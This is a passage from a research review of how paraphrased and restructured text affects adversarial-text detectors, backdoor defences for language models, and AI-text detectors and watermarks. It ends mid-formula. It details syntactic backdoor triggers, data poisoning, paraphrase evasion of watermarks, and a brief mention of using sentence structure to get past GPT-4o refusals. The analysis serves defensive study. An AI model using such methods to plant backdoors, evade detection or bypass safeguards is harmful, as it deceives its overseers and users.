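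A simple control could settle this by having SCPN rewrite sentences into the structure they already have. If the detector flagged these rewrites as often as the restructured ones, it would be recognising SCPN's output, but if it flagged few of them, it would be recognising the change of structure. Neither paper by Wang and colleagues includes this control.

Detection results also depend on the dataset and the victim classifier. *RedHerring Attack* tested WDR on a single word-swap attack, PWWS, across four datasets and several classifiers. WDR's accuracy ranged from 94.0% on AG News to 55.5% on Rotten Tomatoes, both with the classifier ALBERT. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but this spread of almost 40 points is far larger than the gap of about 15 F1 points between word swaps and sentence-level attacks in TextShield's appendix. When two papers use different datasets as well as different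 attacks, comparing their results is therefore little help in judging the effect of the attack.

### SCPN was easy to catch but also a weak attack

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each attack harmed BERT as a victim classifier. On SST-2, SCPN lowered its accuracy from 92.6% to 71.8%, while TextFooler lowered it to 36.2%. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets:

| Dataset | No attack | After SCPN | After TextFooler |
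|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.2% | 67.2% | 16.9% |
| SST-2 | 92.6% | 71.8% | 36.2% |
| MNLI | 84.0% | 66.9% | 11.3% |

This is partly because SCPN, unlike TextFooler, gets no feedback from the classifier.

SCPN is a weak attack, so its detection scores may not show how well the detector catches successful attacks. On MR, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 19 points on a test set of about 1,000 reviews, or roughly 190 successes. But the detection test used 500 of SCPN's altered reviews, so it must have included rewrites that hadn't fooled BERT, several rewrites of the same review, or examples from elsewhere. If many were failed attacks, the F1 of 93.8 shows how well the detector recognised SCPN's output in general, and the successful attacks may have been easier or harder to catch.

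An attacker needs a text that fools the classifier and also gets past the detector. To estimate how often this happens, multiply the accuracy lost to an attack by the share of altered texts that the detector missed. On SST-2, the detector missed 5.4% of SCPN's rewrites and 9.8% of TextFooler's:

```
SCPN:         20.8 × 0.054 ≈ 1 review in 100
TextFooler:   56.4 × 0.098 ≈ 6 reviews in 100
```

On MR the difference is larger, at about 1 and 17 reviews in 100. These figures are rough because they were calculated as if the detector missed successful and failed attacks equally often, but TextFooler was clearly the greater threat to this pair of models.

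The estimate also assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a word-swap attack counted as successful only if the general detector rated the result as probably clean. TextFooler still succeeded on 35.9% of the SST-2 reviews, down from 60.9%, and BERT-Attack on 11.7%, down from 87.3%.

Wang and colleagues left SCPN out of this experiment because its success rate was already low. It would have been worth including, since an attacker can generate paraphrases from many templates and keep one that both models get wrong. The detector's low miss rate on SCPN's ordinary output doesn't show how well it would withstand this attack.

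### Fluent rewrites by people and language models

SCPN dates from 2018, and an attacker today would more likely ask a language model for a paraphrase. The closest recent test is a study of lie detection, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). It used a classifier built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, that classified personal stories as true or invented. People and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote stories to reverse the classification, and had to keep the meaning and roughly the length. They had up to ten attempts per story, with feedback after each one.

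Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories look true to the classifier, compared with 52.7% for the human participants. It made only 4.2% of the true stories look invented, compared with 52.2% for the participants.

Pfründer and colleagues then trained two simple classifiers to tell original stories from rewritten ones, using 30 linguistic features such as reading difficulty, number of sentences and proportion of verbs. On 200 texts held back from training, the two were 80% and 81% accurate.

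| Detector | Rewrites caught | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78% | 19% |
| Random forest | 90% | 29% |

Fluent rewrites therefore left measurable traces, but a detector using them would wrongly flag between a fifth and a third of untouched stories. A trained BERT detector might do better than classifiers with 30 features, though Pfründer and colleagues didn't test one for this purpose.

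Some of these traces involved sentence structure. Llama's rewrites had on average 3.6 to 4.9 fewer sentences than the originals, depending on the direction of the attack, and their reading difficulty rose by seven to nine school grades. In one story, the writer picks up a niece around 9am, then describes breakfast in several short sentences. Llama's version opens "I spent the day with my lovely niece, starting with a delicious breakfast". It combines the sentences but also changes much of the wording, so the detection scores don't show which change led to its detection. The scores also combine the human and Llama rewrites, so they don't show whether one kind was easier to detect.

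Pfründer and colleagues also asked Llama for plain paraphrases, without mentioning deception. A single paraphrase made 35.4% of the invented stories look true to the classifier, compared with 53.8% for a first attempt at a deliberate attack. Somebody who only wanted smoother English could therefore fool the classifier by accident, and a detector can't distinguish that person from an attacker by the text alone. Flagging such a paraphrase is useful if the detector is meant to warn that the classifier may be wrong, but it is a false positive if the detector is meant to identify attackers.

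All these tests measured false positives on texts that nobody had reworded, so they don't show how often a detector flags a text that a person has revised for clarity, which may be the most common kind of restructured text. *RedHerring Attack* gives an idea of the worst case. Its attack adds words next to the influential ones in a text, chosen to trigger the detector while the classifier's prediction stays correct. This lowered the accuracy of WDR by 39 points on average and that of FGWS by about 60. Writers who aren't trying to trigger a detector should cause far fewer false alarms, but the result shows that a small, harmless revision can cause one.

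### No test separates structure from wording

Even detectors designed for many kinds of attack often go untested on paraphrases. *TREATED* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2021) presents a "universal" detector that makes no assumptions about the attack. It divides the layer that represents words as vectors into several parts, builds a slightly different version of the classifier from each, and flags a text when the versions disagree. The method doesn't depend on the attacker having changed single words, so it might work on restructured text. But Zhu and colleagues tested it only on changed letters, changed words and mixtures of the two. The tests of RTD-Guard also leave out restructured text.

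None of the tests of adversarial text described here isolates the effect of structure. SCPN changes some words along with the structure, T3 adds a sentence, and language models usually change both structure and wording. A proper test would need the same program to write four versions of each text: new words in the old structure, the old words in a new structure, both changed, and neither changed. It would also have to use only versions that fool the classifier and keep the meaning, and compare how many of each a detector catches at the same false positive rate.

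The closest evidence comes from research on detecting AI-written text. *Modeling the Attack* tested different alterations separately, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. A detector trained on altered examples caught 69.6% of AI texts after synonym swaps, but 55.9% after sentence reordering and 52.3% after sentence splitting. These figures suggest that changing structure alone can affect detection, although the detector had to decide whether a machine had written the text, not whether someone had altered it to fool a classifier.

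## Can sentence structure be a hidden trigger that word filters miss?

A paraphrase that fools a classifier exploits an existing weakness, but an attacker who can tamper with the training data can create a new one. In a backdoor attack, some training texts contain a trigger, such as an odd word, and carry a label chosen by the attacker. A classifier trained on them learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. It handles all other texts normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem.

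Early triggers for text classifiers were easy to see, including meaningless words like "cf" and whole sentences like "I watched this 3D movie", inserted into a review at random. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) instead used a grammatical form as the trigger, an opening subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. They rewrote texts into this form with SCPN, the template-based paraphraser. The review about the suffering child became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Other rewritten reviews begin with "because", "as", "if" or "that", so the trigger isn't tied to one word.

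To test how visible the triggers were, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 altered reviews with 160 ordinary ones and asked people which ones a machine had changed. The F1 score for spotting altered reviews was 86.8 with an inserted sentence, 72.5 with inserted words, and 9.9 with the structural trigger. Some of the rewrites are not good English, such as one that begins "As a film made by so little wit". The judges perhaps overlooked this because genuine snippets of film reviews can be odd too.

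A classifier trained on the internal encodings of a BERT victim model did much better than the human judges, distinguishing SCPN's rewrites from untouched reviews with 96.6% accuracy. This is consistent with the high scores of the BERT detector that Wang and colleagues trained on SCPN's output. Again, the classifier may have recognised SCPN's style more than the order of the clauses. It also needed labelled examples of the trigger, which a defender doesn't normally have.

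### ONION: delete the words that don't fit

ONION is a filter for inserted triggers that needs no such examples. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that a stray word makes a sentence less fluent. The language model GPT-2 computes the perplexity (unpredictability) of the whole text, p₀, and of the text without word i, p_i:

```
f_i = p_0 − p_i
delete word i if  f_i > t
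```

In "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", removing the trigger "tq" lowers the perplexity by 211, so ONION deletes it. It also deletes "Jagger", whose removal lowers the perplexity by 86. ONION regularly mistakes rare but harmless words for triggers. In one clean review "soccer" scored 86.90, almost the same as the real trigger "mb" in another review, which scored 86.88. These mistakes reduced accuracy on clean text only slightly.

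ONION removed rare-word triggers from 76% of the altered film reviews. The attack succeeded on only 18% of the reviews where the trigger was removed, but it succeeded on every review where the trigger remained.

A structural trigger has no stray word to delete. In "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", the word most closely tied to the trigger is "when". Deleting it leaves "you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", which is less fluent, so ONION would probably keep "when". The restructured reviews were a little more predictable to GPT-2 than ordinary ones, with an average perplexity of 187 compared with 224. Inserted words raised the average to 302.

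The table shows how often each attack on BERT succeeded in the tests by Qi and colleagues, first without a filter and then with ONION. OLID is a collection of posts labelled offensive or not offensive.

| Dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% → 40.3% | 100% → 81.3% | 98.2% → 98.0% |
| OLID | 100% → 52.7% | 100% → 58.7% | 99.2% → 98.9% |
| AG News | 100% → 52.3% | 100% → 36.6% | 99.9% → 97.7% |

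Some of these successes have nothing to do with the backdoor. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, gave restructured texts to a classifier with no backdoor. It still chose the attacker's label for 59% of the OLID posts, 17% of the SST-2 reviews and 4% of the AG News items. On OLID, the attacker's label was "not offensive", so the paraphraser had perhaps removed or garbled many of the insults. The researchers suspect that SCPN's paraphrases often distort the original. The structural backdoor clearly works, but on OLID it accounts for only about 40 points of the 99% success rate.

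### Keep the structure and change the words

If the trigger is a sentence structure, one obvious defence is to rewrite every input into another structure. Qi and colleagues tried this on film reviews. Back-translation through Chinese, which tends to change words more than structure, lowered the attack's success rate against BERT from 98% to 92%. Using SCPN to rewrite every review as a plain noun phrase and verb phrase lowered it to 62%. Both methods also lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean reviews by at least 10 points, so Qi and colleagues consider them impractical.

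*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) keeps a sentence's structure but replaces the words that carry its meaning. The classifier's answer should change if it depends on the meaning and stay the same if it depends on the structure.

The method first decides which words to keep. It leaves punctuation and function words such as "if", "the" and "would" in place, because these hold the structure together. It also leaves rare words, which might be inserted triggers. Each remaining word gets a random replacement with the same part of speech, taken from a list of words that the classifier associates with a different label. The method does this ten times, producing a new text x′ each time:

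```
flag x if, in more than 8 of the 10 trials,
    label(x′) = label(x)  and  confidence in that label > 0.9
```

In one clean example, "a loving little film of considerable appeal" becomes "a cutting little crazy of mad drag", and the label changes from positive to negative. In a triggered example, "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" becomes "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain". The classifier labels both versions positive, so the detector flags the text.

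This approach flags a text if replacing its words doesn't change the classifier's output, whereas word-swap detectors such as FGWS flag a text if the output does change. A detector built for one of these attacks could therefore miss the other.

Li and colleagues tested their method on five structural triggers, with equal numbers of triggered and clean texts. To use ONION as a detector, they flagged a text if deleting its suspicious words changed the label. The table gives F1 scores with BERT as the attacked model. For structural triggers, it shows the average over the five templates, with the range in brackets. DBpedia consists of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

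| Dataset | Structure: token substitution | Structure: ONION | Rare words: token substitution | Rare words: ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5 (90.6–96.3) | 9.9 (3.8–15.9) | 98.2 | 84.7 |
| AG News | 96.0 (92.6–98.6) | 18.0 (5.8–39.3) | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| DBpedia | 96.8 (95.4–97.8) | 14.3 (3.5–31.0) | 98.5 | 99.8 |

ONION caught between 2% and 25% of the structural triggers, depending on the template and dataset. Rewriting each text with SCPN detected them better, with average F1 scores between 43 and 54. STRIP and RAP, which disturb a text and check whether the prediction is unusually stable, always caught fewer than half of the structural triggers.

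Judging by its precision and recall, token substitution wrongly flagged about 7% to 14% of clean film reviews and 2% to 7% of clean texts in the other two datasets. Short reviews may be harder because they contain fewer words to replace.

The method also depends on the trigger surviving when words are replaced. The BITE attack uses a varying set of words associated with the target label as its trigger. It succeeded on 83% of film reviews, but the method detected it with an F1 of only 23. Li and colleagues think the changing trigger words disrupted the method's list of replacements.

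### A trigger has to recur

A backdoor trigger has to appear in many training texts before the classifier learns it, and again whenever the attacker wants to use it. A defender with a large collection of texts can look for this repetition, even if each text seems normal. One-off adversarial texts don't need to share a pattern, since an attacker can move a phrase in one review, turn a statement into a question in the next, and merge two sentences in a third.

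After their detector flags a set of texts, Li and colleagues identify the trigger by parsing the flagged texts that received the most common label and counting their templates. The most common template was the attacker's for all five triggers on all three datasets. It accounted for 68% to 95% of the texts that the parser could analyse, and the second most common template accounted for 3% to 25%.

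Half of the texts in that test contained the trigger, which makes it easy to find by counting sentence templates. Suppose instead that only 100 of 10,000 film reviews start with the trigger's subordinate clause. At the test's error rates, the detector would flag about 96 of these, along with some 1,300 clean reviews. The simple noun-phrase-and-verb-phrase template makes up 32% of the SST-2 training sentences, so it might account for over 400 of the flagged reviews, compared with about 80 for the trigger's template. A plain count would therefore pick the wrong template. A defender could still find the trigger by comparing the flagged reviews with ordinary ones, because its template makes up only about 0.01% of the training sentences, and 80 flagged reviews would be far more than expected.

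He and colleagues look for repetition earlier, in the training data. They treat a backdoor as an extreme case of a spurious correlation, where a superficial feature predicts a label too well. For each feature, they compute a z-score:

```
z = (p̂ − p) / √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

Here p is the share of all texts with a given label, p̂ is the share among texts containing the feature, and n is the number of those texts. If half of all reviews are negative and a feature occurs in 10 reviews, 9 of them negative, z is 2.5. If it occurs in 1,000 and 900 are negative, z is 25. A feature that occurs only once can't score above 1, however strange it is, so this method can't expose a one-off rewrite.

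He and colleagues tried two kinds of feature: the words themselves, and the path through the parse tree from the root to each word's part of speech, such as ROOT → NP → ADJP → RB. They discarded training texts with features whose z-scores were at least about 18 standard deviations from the average. The table shows how this worked against the structural trigger. QNLI is the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question.

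| Dataset | Words: triggered texts missed | Words: clean texts discarded | Tree paths: triggered texts missed | Tree paths: clean texts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.2% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 25.0% |
| OLID | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 24.1% |
| AG News | 25.9% | 12.1% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| QNLI | 0.5% | 2.9% | 10.6% | 10.0% |

Counting words worked surprisingly well against a sentence-structure trigger, and on OLID and QNLI it beat counting tree paths. This is probably because a subordinate clause usually needs a word like "when", "if" or "because". A single "when" isn't unusual enough for ONION to flag, but thousands of extra ones in texts with the same label stand out. So a filter that checks words one text at a time misses this trigger, but one that counts them across the whole collection often catches it.

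Removing most of the triggered texts doesn't always stop the attack. He et al. combined both filters and trained BERT on what was left. The attack's success rate fell from 96% to 30% on SST-2 and from 99% to 19% on QNLI. On OLID it fell to 59%, the same as for a classifier without a backdoor. On AG News, the combined filter missed only 7% of the triggered texts, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

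Repetition also helps the word filter less when fewer training texts contain the trigger. When triggered texts made up 1% of the SST-2 training data instead of 20%, the filter missed 17.1% of them, up from 1.2%. But on QNLI it still missed fewer than 1%.

When a statistical filter flags a link between a sentence structure and a label, the link may be a dangerous shortcut that no attacker planted. Shaib and colleagues found that language models learn links between sentence structure and subject area from ordinary training data. They were also able to use such links to get past the refusals of GPT-4o and a version of OLMo-2, without having poisoned either model.

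### Can an attacker make the pattern unlearnable?

An attacker might choose a trigger that recurs but follows a rule too complicated for a defender to work out. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this can't work if the model can learn the rule only from the labels of the training examples.

The argument is short. Let V(x) be 1 if a text contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker needs a model that gives the planted answer when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally otherwise, and trains it on a set S of examples labelled according to V. Now define:

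```
h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S gives the planted answer to x
       0 otherwise
```

If the backdoor works, h is a good copy of V, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that the defender couldn't learn this way. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the model's weights directly.

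Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the structural trigger from *Hidden Killer*. The backdoored models distinguished triggered from ordinary texts with an accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Models that the defender trained to recognise the trigger scored 0.84. The defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger, which Kaneko suggests getting by probing the model or analysing past incidents. A detector like token substitution might also supply some, though mixed with clean texts.

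### Checking the model instead of the text

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 examine or repair the model instead of checking individual texts. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a scan that identifies a word from the trigger phrase using the model's weights, without running the model. It identified a correct word for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but for none of 16 whose attacker had prepared for the scan. A structural trigger has no fixed phrase to find, though the scan might conceivably find a word like "when".

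Defenders can repair a model without identifying the trigger. *Hidden Killer* remains a standard test of such repairs and is used in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), a structural trigger in Llama-3-8B still worked 23% of the time after repair, compared with 41% under an earlier defence applied while the model is in use.

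*ToxScreen* (2026) sets a broader task, in which a detector must decide whether a language model has been poisoned at all. One of its triggers is a paraphrase of the user's entire instruction. Each poisoned model has a counterpart trained on the same data without the poisoned examples, so a detector that responds only to extra training would flag both.

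## Do detectors of AI-written text fail on restructured text?

Some detectors of AI-written text fail on restructured text, but many lose more accuracy from word swaps than from restructured sentences. Unlike the detectors in earlier sections, these estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. There is no separate victim classifier, because anyone who wants to pass off AI text as human has to fool the detector itself. A false positive is a human-written text flagged as AI-written.

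Paraphrasing can remove the evidence that a language model wrote the original text. But most paraphrasers are also language models and may add new evidence, so detection can become harder or easier.

### Three kinds of evidence

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, sort detectors into three families. The simplest ones need no training. They run the text through a language model and measure how predictable its tokens are, since language models tend to choose likely words:

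```
score(x) = (1/n) · Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})
flag x as AI-written if  score(x) > τ
```

DetectGPT refines this by replacing short stretches of the text and measuring how much its probability falls. The drop is usually larger for AI-written text. Fast-DetectGPT estimates this drop in a single pass, and Binoculars compares how predictable the text is under two related models.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled human and AI texts and can use any feature that separates them. RADAR, for example, learned by competing against a paraphraser.

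A watermark is a hidden pattern that the language model adds as it writes. In the common scheme KGW, the previous token determines which half of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the model slightly favours green tokens. The detector counts them. If g of the T tokens are green, the score is:

```
z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)
```

Ordinary text scores around 0, while a 200-token text with 140 green tokens scores 5.7. Replacing a word can change its colour and the next word's. Moving a phrase changes colours only where the phrase is removed and where it is reinserted. This kind of watermark should therefore survive rearrangement well if the words stay the same.

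### Rewriting words, phrases, sentences and paragraphs

*Stumbling Blocks* is one of the few tests that compare rewriting at several levels. Wang and colleagues took short news texts, most of them written by the language model GPT-J, and altered them in four ways:

- replacing words with synonyms
- masking phrases and letting a language model fill the gaps
- paraphrasing each sentence separately
- paraphrasing the whole text with DIPPER, which can also reorder, merge and split sentences

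The study varied the strength of each attack and compared them at equal BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. At the same score, replacing words usually hurt detection more than paraphrasing sentences. Word replacement brought the AUROC of detectors based on token probabilities close to 0, which means they ranked almost every AI text as more human than the human texts.

Replacing words with rare synonyms can make AI text look human to a detector that measures predictability, even though FGWS uses the same rarity to detect synonym attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten words in a 120-word text each had a probability of 0.3 and their synonyms have a probability of 0.0003. Each swap lowers the word's log probability by 6.9, so the average over the text falls by almost 0.6. Paraphrasing lowers the average less because a paraphraser writes fluent sentences.

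BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, wherever it appears, so moving a phrase probably lowers the score only a little. At equal scores, the paraphrased texts may therefore have changed more in structure than the comparison suggests, which makes their smaller effect more surprising.

Across all the paraphrasing attacks, including synonym swaps, the token-probability detectors kept on average 62% of their original AUROC, the trained classifiers 92%, and the watermark 97%. Only the cross-sentence paraphrase weakened the watermark much. It also replaced words, which may weaken a token watermark more than the new sentence order does.

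Stronger paraphrasing didn't always hide the text better. One trained classifier did worse under light cross-sentence paraphrasing, then better again as it became heavier. Wang and colleagues suggest that the paraphraser's traces gradually replace those of the original generator, and that the detector recognises the mixture in between less well.

Not every trained detector is more vulnerable to word swaps. The results from *Modeling the Attack* mentioned earlier go the other way. (The same paper proposes PIFE, a detector that compares a text with a cleaned-up version of itself.)

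### A watermark in the sentence structure

The clearest case of a detector failing on restructured text is SLAM, a watermark from May 2026 that was designed to be independent of individual words. Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026), in *SLAM*, started with 46,579 pairs of sentences that have the same content but differ in one linguistic feature, such as active or passive voice. They used these pairs to find directions in a language model's internal vectors that correspond to each feature. While the model writes, SLAM pushes its internal vector h along a combination v of these directions, chosen with a secret key:

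```
h ← h + α · v
```

The strength α determines how far. The model can still choose its words freely, but it uses some constructions more often than it otherwise would. To detect the watermark, SLAM runs the finished text through the same model and measures how far the vectors point in each chosen direction d_j:

```
z_j = (average of h · d_j over the text − usual average) / (σ_j / √T)
```

Here σ_j is the usual spread and T is the number of tokens. SLAM combines the scores for all the directions, rescales the result, and flags the text if the rescaled score is at least 2.0. This threshold corresponds to a false positive rate of about 2.3%, where a false positive is a flagged but unmarked text by the same model, not a human text.

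Harel-Canada and Sahai tested SLAM and several token watermarks on 100 prompts with the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. The table shows the share of watermarked texts each detector still caught after an attack, with the smaller model's result first.

| Watermark | Synonym swaps | Words deleted | Sentences shuffled | Phrases refilled | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
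| SLAM | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 12 / 10 |
| KGW | 100 / 99 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 56 / 64 |
| Adaptive | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 99 | 77 / 87 | 68 / 74 |
| SynthID | 85 / 68 | 50 / 40 | 100 / 96 | 72 / 68 | 29 / 14 |

No word-level attack affected SLAM's detection rate, but the paraphraser DIPPER removed the watermark from about nine texts in ten. Harel-Canada and Sahai describe this as the converse of how token watermarks behave, but the table only partly supports that. KGW, a token watermark, also withstood almost every word-level attack, and only DIPPER seriously reduced its detection rate. Under DIPPER, SLAM's rate fell about twice as much as KGW's, but the rate for SynthID, another token watermark, fell nearly as much as SLAM's.

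Both watermarks survive small edits partly because their scores start well above the detection threshold. SLAM's average score before any attack was 14.9 on the smaller model and 11.8 on the larger, against a threshold of 2.0, so an attack has to remove most of the signal before detection fails. The synonym attack was also mild, since it tried to replace 30% of words but left a word alone if it found no synonym.

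It is less certain that the change of structure was what removed SLAM's watermark. The test used DIPPER with a high setting for changing words and a setting of zero for changing order, so the new vocabulary could be responsible instead. The column for refilled phrases offers a rough control. A language model made up to 50 replacements of six-word stretches, each of which had to fit the surrounding text, and SLAM still detected every text. Heavy rewording within the existing sentences therefore doesn't seem to be enough to remove the watermark. But the attack rejected replacements that lowered the text's quality too far, so it may have accepted far fewer than 50.

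Besides clause order, the watermark's 104 linguistic features include verb tenses, word endings, politeness and metaphor, which may explain how it survived the deletion of 30% of the words.

A stronger mark helps in some cases. When SLAM used 15 directions per text instead of 7, detection after DIPPER rose from 10% to 57% on the larger model, but the text scored noticeably lower on an automatic measure of quality. Adding directions did not improve detection on the smaller model.

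### Detectors that lose to different rewrites

A competition shows how much the result depends on the detector. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 entries from nine teams on RAID, a large collection of texts by 11 language models. Some of the texts had been altered by one of 11 attacks, which included paraphrasing once with DIPPER. The teams knew the attacks in advance and had the code for them. The table shows the percentage of AI texts caught at a 5% false positive rate.

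| Detector | Main evidence | No attack | Paraphrase | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos v1.0.2 | Trained classifier | 99.3 | 92.3 | 98.6 |
| Pangram | Trained classifier | 99.3 | 91.6 | 96.2 |
| ALERT v1.1 | Writing style | 91.8 | 57.7 | 87.3 |
| Binoculars | Token probabilities | 79.0 | 80.3 | 43.5 |
| RADAR | Classifier trained on paraphrases | 65.6 | 67.3 | 67.5 |

Leidos and Pangram tied for first place in the part of the competition that tested 11 attacks, each catching 97.7% of AI texts on average. Paraphrasing was the most effective attack against both. They missed fewer than 1% of unaltered AI texts but about 8% of paraphrased ones.

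Detection averaged 60.6% for paraphrases and 61.3% for synonym swaps across all entries and the organisers' own baselines, so the two attacks seem equally hard to detect. But individual detectors differed sharply. ALERT, which uses the kind of stylistic features that help to identify an author, lost 34 points to paraphrasing but fewer than five to synonyms. Binoculars lost 35 points to synonyms and none to paraphrasing. Testing only one of these detectors would therefore make one attack look far less harmful than the other.

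The winners' high scores don't show how well a detector works on text from an unfamiliar paraphraser, because Dugan and colleagues used the same generators, subjects and attacks for training and testing. The scores may also partly reflect giveaways in RAID that are unrelated to writing style. For example, all its AI-written recipes have numbered steps, and none of the human ones do. When the organisers removed the worst of these giveaways, their own classifier's score dropped from 92.7% to 89.7%.

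RADAR was also stable on *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025), a benchmark made from 16,233 short human texts and AI-written counterparts. One task is to tell human texts from AI texts, and another is to tell them from AI texts that a language model has paraphrased three times. When RADAR had two texts to compare, its AUROC was 0.910 on the plain AI texts and 0.909 on the paraphrased ones, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.787 to 0.606.

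Most of the 11 detectors were close to guessing before any paraphrasing, so the claim in the paper's abstract that detectors fail catastrophically on repeatedly paraphrased text is misleading. Seven of the 11 were general language models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V2.5, that were just prompted for a judgement. Even RADAR caught only about 6% of single AI sentences at a 1% false positive rate, whether or not they were paraphrased. One sentence may be too short to judge. In the test described below, cutting documents to 50 words reduced Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 72% to 32%.

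Zha and colleagues also gave detectors the harder task of distinguishing human-written from AI-written originals after a language model had paraphrased both. RADAR's AUROC fell to 0.748 for pairs and 0.633 for single sentences. Detectors could still find signs of a machine in the paraphrased wording, but had trouble determining whether a machine had also written the original.

### When people paraphrase their own writing

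That question matters in practice, because people run their own writing through paraphrasers and translation programs. Most tests alter only the AI texts and compare them with untouched human ones. *Attacking Only Half the Data*, from October 2026, compares this one-sided method with a two-sided one. If S is the detector's score, H and M are the human and AI texts, and the subscript a marks an altered version, the two measures are:

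```
one-sided:   AUROC( S(H),   S(M_a) )
two-sided:   AUROC( S(H_a), S(M_a) )
```

Paraphrasing only the AI-written texts in RAID with DIPPER raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.85 to 0.93, so paraphrasing appeared to help the detector. The AUROC was only 0.81 when the human texts were paraphrased too, because DIPPER leaves its traces in them as well.

The next table shows the results when each detector's threshold is fixed so that it flags 1% of unaltered human texts. The first three columns of figures give the share of AI texts each detector caught.

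| Detector | AI, unaltered | AI, after DIPPER | AI, after synonym swaps | Human texts flagged after DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 69% | 59% | 22% | 20% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Average log probability | 21% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% | 7% |

Synonym swaps reduced detection more than DIPPER for seven of the nine detectors tested, even though they replaced only about a fifth of the words and, by an automatic measure, preserved the meaning better. They caused almost no extra false positives because they made both human and AI texts look more human. DIPPER, however, can cause detectors to flag human writing as AI-generated. Binoculars would wrongly flag about 140 of every 1,000 people who put their own work through DIPPER, compared with 10 of every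 1,000 who did not.

Back-translation had an even larger effect on RADAR in a second collection of texts, DetectRL. The one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, but the two-sided AUROC was 0.554, barely better than guessing. RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts as AI-written after back-translation.

These results are for DIPPER applied once. *Attacking Only Half the Data* also cites a paraphraser that was trained to evade several detectors and reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate. A detector's score against DIPPER is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a paraphraser built for evasion.

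### How the threshold changes the answer

After paraphrasing, the one-sided AUROC of Binoculars rose, but the share of texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%. An example with invented scores shows how both can happen. Suppose five human texts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the detector flags anything above 5.

| | Scores of five AI texts | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before paraphrasing | 9, 9, 9, 0, 0 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
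| After paraphrasing | 6, 6, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 22/25 = 0.88 | 2 of 5 |

The paraphraser has made the AI texts more alike. The two that looked most human now score above most of the human texts, which raises the AUROC, but one of the obvious AI texts now scores below the threshold. *Attacking Only Half the Data* found similar levelling in real scores. After paraphrasing with DIPPER, all nine detectors caught a smaller share of the AI texts, although the AUROC rose for five of them. A school or publisher has to pick a threshold, so the share caught is the more useful figure.

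A loose threshold can make a detector look robust. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu tested a RoBERTa classifier on AI texts translated from English into French, then German, then back into English. Only 2% escaped detection. They also had the language model Mistral-7B rewrite texts three times to sound more human and vary their sentence structure, and 5% of those escaped.

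At the same threshold, however, the classifier flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. A detector that flags three quarters of formal human writing will flag most paraphrases too. With a threshold strict enough to clear all the human abstracts, it caught 1.2% of AI texts. (The paper also gives the classifier a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on scientific abstracts, which would mean that some threshold separates the two groups almost completely. The figures probably come from different samples.)

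Creanga and Dinu conclude that rewriting made the texts easier to detect, but the classifier's average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491, which suggests they became slightly harder to detect. Verb variety, the number of different verbs divided by the total number, did rise from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57. But short texts have less room to repeat a verb, and the rewrites contained 18 verbs on average, compared with 50 in the AI texts and 62 in the human ones. Much of the difference could therefore be due to length.

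Another detector, SurpMark, did very well on paraphrased text. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, sort the tokens of a text into about six levels, from predictable to highly surprising, and count how often each level follows each other level:

```
M(j | i) = (times level j follows level i) / (times any level follows level i)
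score = D(M_AI, M_text) − D(M_human, M_text)
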